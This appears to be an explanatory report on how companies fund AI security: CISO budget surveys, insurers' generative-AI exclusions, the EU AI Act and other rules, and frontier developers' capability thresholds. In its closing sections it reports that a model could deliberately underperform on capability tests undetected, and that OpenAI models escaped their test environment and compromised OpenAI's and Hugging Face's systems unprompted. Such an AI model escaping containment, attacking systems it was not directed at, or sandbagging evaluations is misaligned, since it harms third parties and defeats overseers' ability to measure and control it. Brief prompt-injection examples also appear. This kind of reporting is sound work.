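| Thales | About 25% put security for AI in their top three | Securing AI |
| ETR | Protecting language models is the top budget priority | Securing AI |
| IANS research firm | 69% pick AI for new money | Probably AI for defence |
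| EY | AI solutions to take a larger share of budgets | AI for defence |
| PwC | 46% say AI-enabled attacks influence spending | AI-enabled attacks |
| PwC | 58% put AI in their top five priorities | Cannot be sorted |
| KPMG | Nearly 70% spend over 11% on AI-related initiatives | Cannot be sorted |
| ISG | 58% say budgets are too small for AI-related risks | Cannot be sorted |
| RH-ISAC | Nearly 90% expect AI-related security spending to rise | Cannot be sorted |

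None of these surveys gives a separate spending figure for AI failures. Help Net Security reports that some retail and hospitality CISOs mentioned the accuracy of AI output as a concern, but that leaks through public AI tools topped the list, followed by insider misuse and gaps in governance. A company that pays somebody to check its chatbot's answers may well record the cost under customer service, where a security survey won't count it.

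### Is there any new money?

Security budgets in the IANS survey grew by 5% on average, but median growth was zero. About 10% of companies cut their budgets, 45% kept them flat and 45% raised them. For the overall average to reach 5%, the companies that raised their budgets must have done so by at least 11% on average. A CISO who quotes the 5% figure to a finance director would therefore overstate the typical company's budget growth.

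Other surveys found more growth. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), based on a March survey of 302 security leaders, reports that their spending rose 12% in 2025, well above the 7% expected. In PwC's survey, 84% of security and finance leaders expected an increase in the coming year. That figure may be higher because it measures expectations. In the IANS survey, 45% of CISOs had an increase in 2026, but 64% expect one in 2027. BCG's respondents reported actual spending, so the difference there may come from the samples. BCG's was global and IANS's was American, and the companies may also have differed in size or wealth.

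In September 2026 Chris Schueler, chief executive of the security-services company Cyderes, said he had spent three months asking every CISO, "what budget have you gotten to secure AI?" Alspach (2026) reports in *‘Not One’ CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI* that none had received any additional budget for it. Six days later, news articles reported that AI was the leading use for new security money.

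Both can be true, since Schueler asked about securing AI and the IANS figure mostly concerns using AI for defence. The CISOs in the survey were also naming a priority, which doesn't mean they had received money for it. If 69% chose AI and 55% had flat or shrinking budgets, at least 24% were in both groups. They may have been thinking of next year, or of money they could free by cancelling something else.

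Schueler's remark is harder to reconcile with the Thales survey, in which 30% of organisations had a dedicated AI security budget, up from 20% a year earlier. If he had asked ten CISOs picked at random from organisations like those, the chance that none had such a budget would be about 3%, and it would be lower if he asked more than ten, as he presumably did.

One explanation is that companies can fund a dedicated budget with existing money, so the rise in "new security budgets" that Thales describes may not mean higher total spending. Schueler's contacts also weren't a random sample, and a CISO has good reason not to mention new funding to the head of a security supplier.

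A larger survey supports a weaker version of Schueler's claim. The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 CISOs worldwide, and eight in ten said their companies expected them to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise (Jones, 2026, *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use*). A CISO who received some extra money, but too little, could agree with that statement. Schueler is probably right about most companies, but not all.

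In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026), Gary Brickhouse, CISO of the security company GuidePoint, attributes the delay to chief executives, who he thinks will ask harder questions about the return on AI before they ask about its security. Until it is clear how the business will use the tools, security teams concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes. Brickhouse expects budgets to rise around 2027, which would benefit his company. His explanation differs from the usual complaint that executives find AI risk abstract, because an executive may understand the risk and still hesitate to buy three years of protection for an agent that the company might abandon within months.

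### Four ways to pay

In the Thales survey, 30% of organisations gave AI security its own budget line. A separate line lets a company compare the spending with results and makes it harder to divert the money unnoticed to firewalls. Spending may also grow once it has its own line. Of the organisations in the IANS survey that had raised AI security spending by more than 10%, Lagonsin reports that 75% expected another rise of that size.

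Visibility also makes the AI budget line easier to cut. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 750 IT decision-makers responsible for security, which Sapio Research conducted in December 2025 for Exabeam, a seller of security operations software. AI and automation were the top driver of budget growth, at 44%. AI was also the top answer, again at 44%, when respondents were asked what they would cut first if money became tight, though these needn't be the same people. Respondents also found AI the hardest security investment to justify to the business, at 32%.

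The Exabeam survey was mainly about using AI for defence, so it doesn't show that companies would cut protection for their own AI first. Cutting a defensive AI tool may be sensible if the old method still works. But cutting the controls on an agent while leaving it running leaves the risk in place. A budget that lists both the tools and the controls under "AI" makes that mistake easier to make.

A separate budget line can also encourage organisations to buy separate tools, all of which someone has to monitor. Organisations in the Thales survey had six AI security tools on average, and 60% had five or more.

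Organisations more commonly fund AI security by moving money from other security work. In the Thales survey, 53% paid for it from existing security budgets. That share seems unchanged from the year before. Thales (2025) found that 73% were investing in AI-specific security tools from new or existing budgets, and subtracting the 20% with dedicated budgets leaves 53%. If the two surveys used the same categories, all the net growth came from dedicated budgets. RH-ISAC also says that increases in AI-related security spending will often come from reallocation, and Help Net Security reports that only a smaller group of CISOs expected AI to raise their total budget.

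A CISO can move money quickly, often without asking the board, and doing so can be the right decision. Suppose the shop had bought the extra ransomware protection that cost $150,000 a year and saved only $100,000. If a ransomware attack wouldn't bankrupt it, the shop could drop that protection, pay $90,000 for the refund control that saves $210,000, and be $170,000 a year better off on average. But a CISO in a hurry may cut whatever is easiest to cancel, such as a yearly test of the backups, and nobody will notice until the company needs the backups.

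Few security leaders admit to planning such cuts. In BCG's survey, only 10% expected to spend less on firewalls and 9% on backup and recovery, and no named product type exceeded 10%. Some of the money may come from buying the same protection from fewer suppliers, since most of BCG's respondents had already consolidated suppliers in 18 of 24 product categories. That is probably the least painful source of money, but it runs out once the duplicate products have been cancelled.

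Some money appears to have moved to software, which rose from 29% of the average budget to 35% in a year, according to IANS. In a flat $10 million budget, that would shift $600,000 to software from everything else. AI security tooling makes up 3% of the budget, so it could explain at most half of the rise.

McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* predicts more reallocation. It projects that cybersecurity budgets will grow by about 2.5% a year for three years, while the share for "agentic solutions" more than triples to 15%. Over that period, a $10 million budget would grow by about $770,000. Spending on agentic solutions would rise from less than $500,000 to about $1.6 million, so at least $350,000 would have to come from other security spending. "Agentic solutions" could include both tools that govern a company's agents and agents that do security work, so this is another figure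 that doesn't show how much would be spent on securing AI.

Schueler prefers a third method, in which the company sets aside part of every major AI investment for controls. He hasn't seen any company do it, and none of the surveys reports how common it is. Under this method, a manager who proposes an agent must count the cost of protecting it before deciding whether it is worth having. Developers can also build in a control such as the warehouse check from the start, which is usually easier than adding it later.

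A fixed percentage of the project budget would suit some projects badly. At 5%, a $1 million system that summarises internal meetings would get $50,000 for protection, while a $50,000 refund agent would get only $2,500, even though it can give away money. Basing the sum on what the system can read and do would make more sense. Even then, project money tends to end at launch, but testing and monitoring have to continue for as long as the system runs. Project budgets also can't pay for controlling shadow AI, such as a sales manager's use of a private chatbot, because no project exists until somebody discovers the use.

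A company can rely on features that suppliers add to products it already has. BCG found that 63% of respondents used established security platforms, such as those of CrowdStrike and Microsoft, for AI tools, and 29% used AI-enabled security start-ups. Staff already know the product, and the CISO avoids a new contract. A small company with no AI specialist may have no other practical option.

BCG reports that established suppliers are asking customers to pay more for these features, and Jones quotes IANS researchers who describe suppliers as "racing to monetize the AI hype". A company might pay an extra $100,000 at renewal for an assistant that helps analysts write reports but doesn't stop the company's own AI agent from following instructions in a stranger's email. Its CISO could then truthfully report higher AI spending in one survey while telling Schueler that there was no new money to secure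 AI.

BCG asked security leaders how they expected AI adoption to affect their overall cybersecurity spending over the next three to five years. The largest group, 49%, expected one or two years of higher spending before growth returned to normal, and another 15% expected growth to keep accelerating. Only 18% expected companies mainly to move money between categories. BCG's respondents were more optimistic than the retail and hospitality CISOs, but they were forecasting spending for years whose budgets have not yet been approved.

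Higher spending hasn't yet produced many controls specific to AI. BCG found that 41% of organisations used formal AI governance processes, 23% monitored or logged agents, and fewer than 20% had systems to detect prompt injection. The survey had only 70 respondents, so the 23% represents about 16 organisations.

### Who owns the risk

PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk management. The most common answer was the technology function (29%), followed by a dedicated AI leader or function (26%) and the CISO or cyber function (17%). The other 28% gave some other answer. A third of respondents said their organisation had appointed someone to a dedicated AI role, such as chief AI officer, so at some companies the person in that role evidently isn't accountable for AI risk.

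The choice of owner could change what a company pays for. If the shop's technology chief owns the refund agent's risks, the technology department can add the warehouse check to the payment system itself, but it may have promised to launch the agent by a certain date. An AI leader is more likely to know about the wrong answers on returns, but may be reluctant to delay a project meant to prove the value of AI. A CISO will probably look for jailbreaks and data leaks first. The CISO might leave the wrong answers to customer service, and would need the technology department's help to change the payment system.

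The way a company divides its accounts between departments can discourage all of them. If the CISO pays $90,000 for the refund control, the $210,000 saving appears in customer service's accounts. The security department looks $90,000 more expensive, even though the shop gains $120,000. Charging the control to customer service, which uses the agent and suffers the losses, would put the cost and the saving in the same accounts.

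In the IANS survey, AI funding rose at about 70% of organisations that tracked it as a separate line or subcategory, according to Lagonsin, compared with 42% of those that included it in the general security budget and 31% of those that paid for it through IT, data or innovation budgets. This breakdown by budget is only an indirect comparison of results under different owners, but PwC's survey doesn't compare them at all.

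A company that has already decided to spend more on AI has a good reason to create a separate budget line, so the line may be a result of the increase and not its cause. A CISO may also fail to notice an increase in the innovation department's budget. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't establish that a CISO should ask for a separate line. "AI funding" here also includes AI for defence.

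CISOs are often responsible for securing AI systems without having authority over them. In RH-ISAC's survey, 70% of CISOs said AI had become part of their responsibilities, but only 17% of PwC's respondents considered the CISO or cyber function accountable for AI risk. The surveys covered different industries and used different wording, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a company can easily ask its CISO to secure a system that another department chose, paid for and can refuse to switch off.

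ISG found that security teams most often shared ownership of AI projects with data, IT or engineering, and had joint rights to decide how the company used AI. Some other security teams could only advise, while others wrote and enforced the rules. Shared ownership makes sense for the refund agent, whose faults involve several departments, as long as one named person can stop it at any hour. In the same study, 27% of decision-makers said their security architecture and policies didn't explicitly cover AI systems, and another 58% said they covered AI only partly, with known gaps.

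Who owns the company may affect the size of the budget more than any of these people do. According to Muncaster, IANS named ownership structure and financial performance as the organisational factors that mattered most for budget growth. Security budgets increased at 71% of companies backed by venture capital, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. IANS research director Nick Kakolowski said the organisations with the greatest momentum were using the business's interest in AI to get funding for security work that makes AI use possible. A CISO can do this at either kind of company, though it will work better where more money is available.

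Senior executives may also see the conventional risks that compete with AI for funding differently from other staff. In the Thales survey, 78% of chief executives, presidents and managing directors said their organisation had not suffered a breach of its on-premises systems, compared with 58% of all respondents. For cloud breaches, the figures were 62% and 54%. Part of the gap could reflect real differences in breaches, because the executives and more junior respondents may have worked at different organisations. Thales suggests that such gaps between executives and other respondents can affect companies' security priorities. If so, some executives may be underestimating conventional risks as well as AI risks, and a CISO who wants money for either would have to start with the company's own record of breaches.

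## What do insurers, regulators and customers make companies pay for?

When a finance director turns down a CISO's request for money, nothing may go wrong for years. The consequences of refusing an insurer, a regulator or a large customer are usually more definite, such as an uninsured loss, a fine or a lost contract.

Suppose it would cost the shop $40,000 a year to have outsiders test its agent for wrong answers, and the tests would prevent $15,000 of refunds. The shop should decline. Then a hotel group offers to buy its staff uniforms from the shop, which would bring in $200,000 of profit a year, but only if the shop has its AI tested. Declining the tests would now also mean losing that profit, so the head of sales will probably ask for the testing money before the CISO does.

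An unlikely fine adds much less to a company's expected loss than the full amount of the fine. If the shop had a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 fine for not testing, its expected annual loss would rise by $10,000, and the tests would still cost more than they saved. The board might pay for them anyway, since few directors want a record of having decided to break the law because they didn't expect to be caught.

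### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a loss that AI had caused. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" with the "silent cyber" of twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber insurance.

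The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many US insurers use. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies cover claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three when the harm arises out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and finished work.

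The words "arising out of" could make the exclusion broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

The insurer W.R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability policies and policies that protect directors and officers. It applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, so an accusation that a company used AI could be enough to trigger it. The exclusion also applies if a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as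 Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

An exclusion can make a safety measure worth buying. Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer that a camping stove is safe to use inside a tent, and the injured customer wins $600,000. Under an ordinary policy with a $10,000 deductible, the shop pays $10,000 and the insurer pays the rest. If the policy includes the generative AI exclusion CG 40 47, the shop could have to pay it all. At a 1% chance per year, the shop's expected annual loss rises from $100 to $6,000. A $2,000 test that halved the chance would save the shop $50 a year without the exclusion and $3,000 a year with it.

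### How far the exclusions have spread

The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage searched US state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, Rosanes reports. The records are filings with state regulators, although the headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), describes the 2,369 as policies. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could create 40 records, and each might later affect thousands of policies or none.

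Insurers often file forms that they may never use. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The lawyer Alana McMullin expected rapid adoption but added that insurers with aggressive exclusions could lose customers to competitors.

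Regulators don't seem to be blocking insurers' requests. CSIS cites a news report that they approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Big “I” analysed filings between January and 21 April and found that just over 41% were approved, but fewer than 1% were rejected outright. Most of the rest were presumably awaiting a decision or didn't need formal approval, so the lower approval rate doesn't indicate resistance from regulators.

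By late 2026, many of the largest US insurers could exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies, but nobody had published a reliable count of businesses that had lost this cover. A company can check whether it is still covered by reading its renewal, including the definitions. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover without changing a policy's main terms.

### What ordinary policies may still pay for

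Different AI losses fall under different policies, and the insurer and the customer may disagree about each one. The table applies points from several sources to earlier examples. The law firm Jones Day (2026) discusses hiring tools. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the question about unauthorised access in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and Rosanes describes the likely dispute over deepfake payments in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

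| Loss | Policy that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks a bookkeeper into sending money | Crime or cyber | Whether the payment was voluntary |
| Hidden text makes a mail agent send out invoices | Cyber | Whether this was unauthorised access to a computer |
| An AI hiring tool discriminates | Employment practices | Whether the policy excludes AI |
| A chatbot's advice leads to an injury | General liability | Whether the harm arose out of generative AI |
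| A consultant's report cites invented research | Professional liability | Whether an absolute exclusion applies |

The dispute over hidden text matters for anyone who uses an agent, because many cyber policies were written to cover someone getting into a system without permission. The mail agent had permission to read the email and send the invoices. CSIS mentions advice that CISOs check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage caused by an agent.

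It isn't clear how long cyber policies will remain the most reliable cover for AI losses. Big "I"'s *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* says that cyber insurers still cover deepfake fraud and that AI exclusions are a problem in other policies. But Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, reports that insurers are rapidly adding them to cyber renewals too. The same month, Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) described insurers reviewing their wording after AI developers disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies. ISO has also begun drafting exclusions for AI agents, according to CSIS.

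Many of the shop's AI losses were never insured. General liability insurance doesn't normally cover money that a fraudster tricks a refund agent into paying. Covering that loss usually requires a crime policy, which CSIS says most companies don't have. A wrong answer that costs the shop $60 falls far below any likely deductible, even if the agent gives it thousands of times a year. The new exclusions therefore give the shop no extra reason to fix either problem, but they do give it a good reason to stop the agent from offering safety advice.

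### What specialist insurers want to see

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Published limits are easier to find than premiums. CSIS reports that Armilla covers hallucinations and other failures for up to $25 million per customer, and that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers up to $50 million for AI agents. Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized businesses in November (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). These limits would easily cover most of the AI failures on record, but a fault on the scale of the CrowdStrike outage could cause losses many times larger.

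Munich Re sells its policy only after an AI system's error rate has been measured. It agrees on a threshold with the customer and pays if the system's error rate exceeds it. The shop's own test put its agent's error rate at 0.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be more than twice that. An insurer that guaranteed 0.5% on that evidence might owe money from the first day, so it would want a larger test or a higher threshold.

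AIUC combines a standard, an audit and insurance, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. The standard, AIUC-1, calls for outside testing of an agent's resistance to attack, its tendency to hallucinate and its use of tools. For the shop, that would mean testing how the agent handles manipulative messages, whether it gives wrong answers about returns and how it issues refunds. The insurer Beazley instead relies on structured questions about how applicants govern their AI, which cost less to answer than outside testing but produce answers that are harder to check.

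Other policies exclude the companies most likely to need them. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber insurance in 2024, but only for businesses that develop or deploy their own models. CSIS notes that this excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT. An insurer can more easily inspect a model its customer controls, but most companies use models controlled by an outside provider.

Insurers' main difficulty is that they know far less than their customers about how those customers use AI. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, found that companies which had suffered serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in buying cover. If those companies are also more likely to have another incident, an insurer that charges everyone the average price will attract the riskiest customers and lose money. Insurers can use test results to charge careful companies less.

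Demand for insurance that explicitly covers generative AI seems real but untested. In the association's 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, but their answers didn't commit them to buying it.

AIUC estimates in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. AIUC would profit if companies bought separate cover instead. But if the estimate is even roughly right, many companies have some protection that they don't know about and could lose at the next renewal.

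### Duties that already apply, and duties that don't yet

Breach-notification laws have long supported conventional security. California's took effect in 2003, and every US state has had one since 2018. Under the European Union's data-protection law, a company must generally report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A CISO can therefore tell the board whom the company must notify after a breach and how soon. Companies have no similar duty to notify a customer when an AI system gives them a wrong answer about a product.

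If an AI email agent sends customers' records to a stranger, the company has the same duty to report it as if someone had stolen a laptop holding those records. A CISO may therefore get money to secure the agent more easily by describing the risk as a reportable data breach than as prompt injection.

The EU's AI Act goes further, but its most relevant duties haven't taken effect. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. Suppliers will have to test these systems against measures chosen in advance, make them suitably accurate and secure, including against attacks such as data poisoning, and report serious incidents. Companies that use the systems will also have duties, including human oversight and monitoring. The law covers both accidental errors and deliberate attacks, which security rules seldom do.

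These duties were meant to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. The duties for stand-alone systems will therefore apply for only the last 30 days of 2027. A company may still need to start work earlier, because a supplier can't test and document a hiring system in a month, but its finance director now has a reasonable argument for delaying the spending.

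CSIS gives the EU AI Act's maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but that maximum is for banned practices. For most breaches of the duties for high-risk AI systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €60 million rather than €140 million. A CISO who used the larger figure in a budget request for a hiring tool would make the potential fine look more than twice as large as it is.

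The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The Act's transparency rules, which began on 2 August 2026, still require suppliers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. A chatbot that identifies itself as an AI can meet this requirement even if it invents a returns policy.

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies shows how a regulator can influence a budget directly. Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services must assess their risks, run penetration tests every year and report certain incidents within 72 hours. Since a 2023 amendment, a company's board must also confirm that management has allocated enough resources to cybersecurity, so directors share responsibility for an inadequate budget.

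In October 2024 the department issued guidance on how the rule applies to AI. The guidance created no new duties and focused on criminals who use AI, theft of data held by AI systems, and weaknesses at suppliers. A bank could use it to justify training staff to spot deepfakes or limiting what an AI assistant can read, but it would be much less help in justifying checks on whether a chatbot explains overdraft fees correctly.

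### Standards and customers' questions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the refund agent, the shop would name an owner, list what the agent can do and whom it might harm, test it, and then decide which repairs to fund. The framework covers unreliable answers as well as attacks, but it doesn't set a maximum error rate.

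NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI, from December 2025, is also voluntary. It suggests AI priorities for each goal in the agency's general cybersecurity framework, such as controlling access and recovering from incidents. A CISO who already organises the budget around that framework can put the AI work under existing headings.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, consider the effects on other people, audit its own work and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that it meets these requirements. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working process, but a company could hold one while its agent still gave a refund to 6% of the people who sent it a message designed to get one.

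| Requirement | Who has to follow it | Does it cover false answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach-notification laws | Most companies that hold personal data | Only if the answer discloses such data |
| EU high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of listed systems, from December 2027 | Yes |
| New York's financial rule | Financial companies licensed by the department | Rarely |
| NIST AI framework | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Yes |
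| NIST profile for AI | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Only in part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody, unless a contract says so | Yes, as a risk to manage |

Customers often set requirements in their contracts. Large buyers send suppliers security questionnaires, which may cover whether the supplier has a certificate, when it last ran a penetration test, which AI models it uses and whether it trains them on customers' data. The buyer may also want proof of insurance. CSIS says businesses routinely turn away suppliers that can't show the right cover, so a company whose policy excludes AI could lose a contract even if it never makes a claim.

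Lovable, whose AI agent writes software, obtained an AIUC-1 certificate that comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes the certificate as aimed at customers' purchasing departments. A company that has to pass such a check can treat testing as a cost of selling and take it out of the security budget altogether.

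The shop has much less influence over its own AI supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. If the shop pays $24,000 a year for its model and loses $230,000 to refund fraud, it could recover at most $24,000, and only if it could show that the supplier was at fault. Large developers protect customers against some copyright claims, but that protection doesn't cover refund fraud.

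### Does the money buy protection or paperwork?

A company can satisfy many of these demands without becoming safer. On a questionnaire, the shop can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your AI systems for prompt injection?" after running 50 trials and fixing nothing. If it then spends its $90,000 on a consultant and a certificate, it will have no money left for the check that would stop the fraud.

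Cyber insurance gives this objection some support. In a 2025 study that CSIS summarises, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff concluded that insurers had largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They may also have helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms.

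CSIS replies that cyber insurers failed because they couldn't see inside their customers' systems and didn't pool incident records, and that AI insurers could avoid both problems. But most AI insurers can't see inside their customers' systems either, so CSIS is proposing a fix more than rebutting the criticism. CSIS also claims in the same report that insurers' requirements determined companies' cybersecurity practices, which is hard to reconcile with Schwarcz and Wolff's findings.

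Car insurance is a better precedent. Since 1959, US car insurers have funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced how manufacturers design cars. The institute crashes cars itself, so it doesn't have to rely on manufacturers' word that they are safe. A red team can test an AI agent in a similar way, although the result may no longer hold when the supplier changes the model.

There is also evidence that a legal duty can reduce harm without prescribing a particular defence. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states before and after they adopted breach-notification laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The effect is modest for laws that now cover the whole country. Some of the reduction may have come from breach victims protecting themselves after being notified, so the estimate doesn't show how much more companies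 spent on security.

Companies can also lose their insurance cover by making false claims about their security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly claimed to require a second proof of identity, such as a code, at login. The company agreed to the cancellation. The risk of losing cover gives a CISO a good argument for putting in place the controls the company claims to have, but in this case the insurer checked only after the attack.

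Some paperwork is useful in itself, such as a list of a company's AI agents. Many organisations in the EMA survey had no reliable list, and a company can't restrict agents it has lost track of. An auditor who insists on a list may do more good than another month of testing.

Better questions from buyers would help with the rest. A buyer could ask how many trials the shop ran, on which version, what went wrong and what the shop changed afterwards. It could also ask what is the most money the agent can give away in a day, which a shop can't answer well without setting a limit.

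## How do AI developers fund protection against harms that have not happened yet?

Insurers and customers mostly ask about losses that have already happened. The companies that build the most capable AI models also have to consider harms that have not happened yet, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into dozens of power stations by itself.

Expected annual loss is little help in budgeting for harms that have not happened yet. Suppose a developer thinks a new model could lead to $200 billion of damage. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $200 million. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $2 million, and a finance director could use that figure to reject almost any safeguard. The developer cannot tell which estimate is closer, because there are no past events to check them against. Most of the damage would also fall on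 people outside the company.

Several developers therefore name a dangerous capability in advance, test new models for it, and commit to safeguards if a model has it.

### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It covers a capability only if someone can describe how it would lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Harm is new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021.

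Risks that meet that condition almost certainly have no loss history. The condition also excludes nearly everything in an ordinary company's risk register, including false answers about products.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each kind of capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones.

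A threshold determines when the company spends, but not how much. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and somebody has to judge what is sufficient. The company can also end up paying for protection against a danger that was never real, and it may never find out that the money was wasted.

The rule also depends on the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound, because better tools or longer attempts might reveal more capability. It also reports that the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected when testers pushed it to. A model could therefore have a dangerous capability and still score below the threshold.

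### Who decides, and who can make exceptions

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leadership is therefore responsible for both the decision on safeguards and any sales lost if a model is late.

If a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that the change doesn't increase the overall risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The reasoning is that holding back one model protects few people if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the overall risk had increased, and would do so while losing customers.

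The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards required for each, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

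The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a roadmap for safety work, risk reports, outside review of those reports, and governance. The old safety levels now have only an appendix of notes, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. A risk report can describe a danger more fully than a pass mark can, but a finance director can't work out from the report alone what the company must buy before the next launch.

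Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its September 2025 framework, when a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews the safety case before releasing the model to the public. In an earlier version, from February 2025, the company warned that Google's adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore taken competitors into account in their safety policies in some form.

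### From a test result to a delay

OpenAI's Astra models are the first the company has rated Critical, so they show what such a threshold costs in practice. During internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026, other OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it.

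| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or decided |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that lacks stricter security |
| 18 August | It discloses a two-week pause in some training, and its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | It rates Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
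| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Mid-November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra with the same rating |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced new controls based on a few days of preliminary results, before the company was sure they were needed. The controls included isolated test environments, encryption of the model, and monitoring of every use in which Astra acted as an agent. This is a sensible way to use a threshold, because a developer that waited for certainty could spend months working on a dangerous model with only ordinary security.

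It is less clear that the threshold caused the longest delays. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and the company used the pause to repair weaknesses in its training systems. The incident and the first Astra results came within weeks of each other, so an outsider can't separate their effects. The incident may have led OpenAI to fund much of its protection against a harm that had not yet happened.

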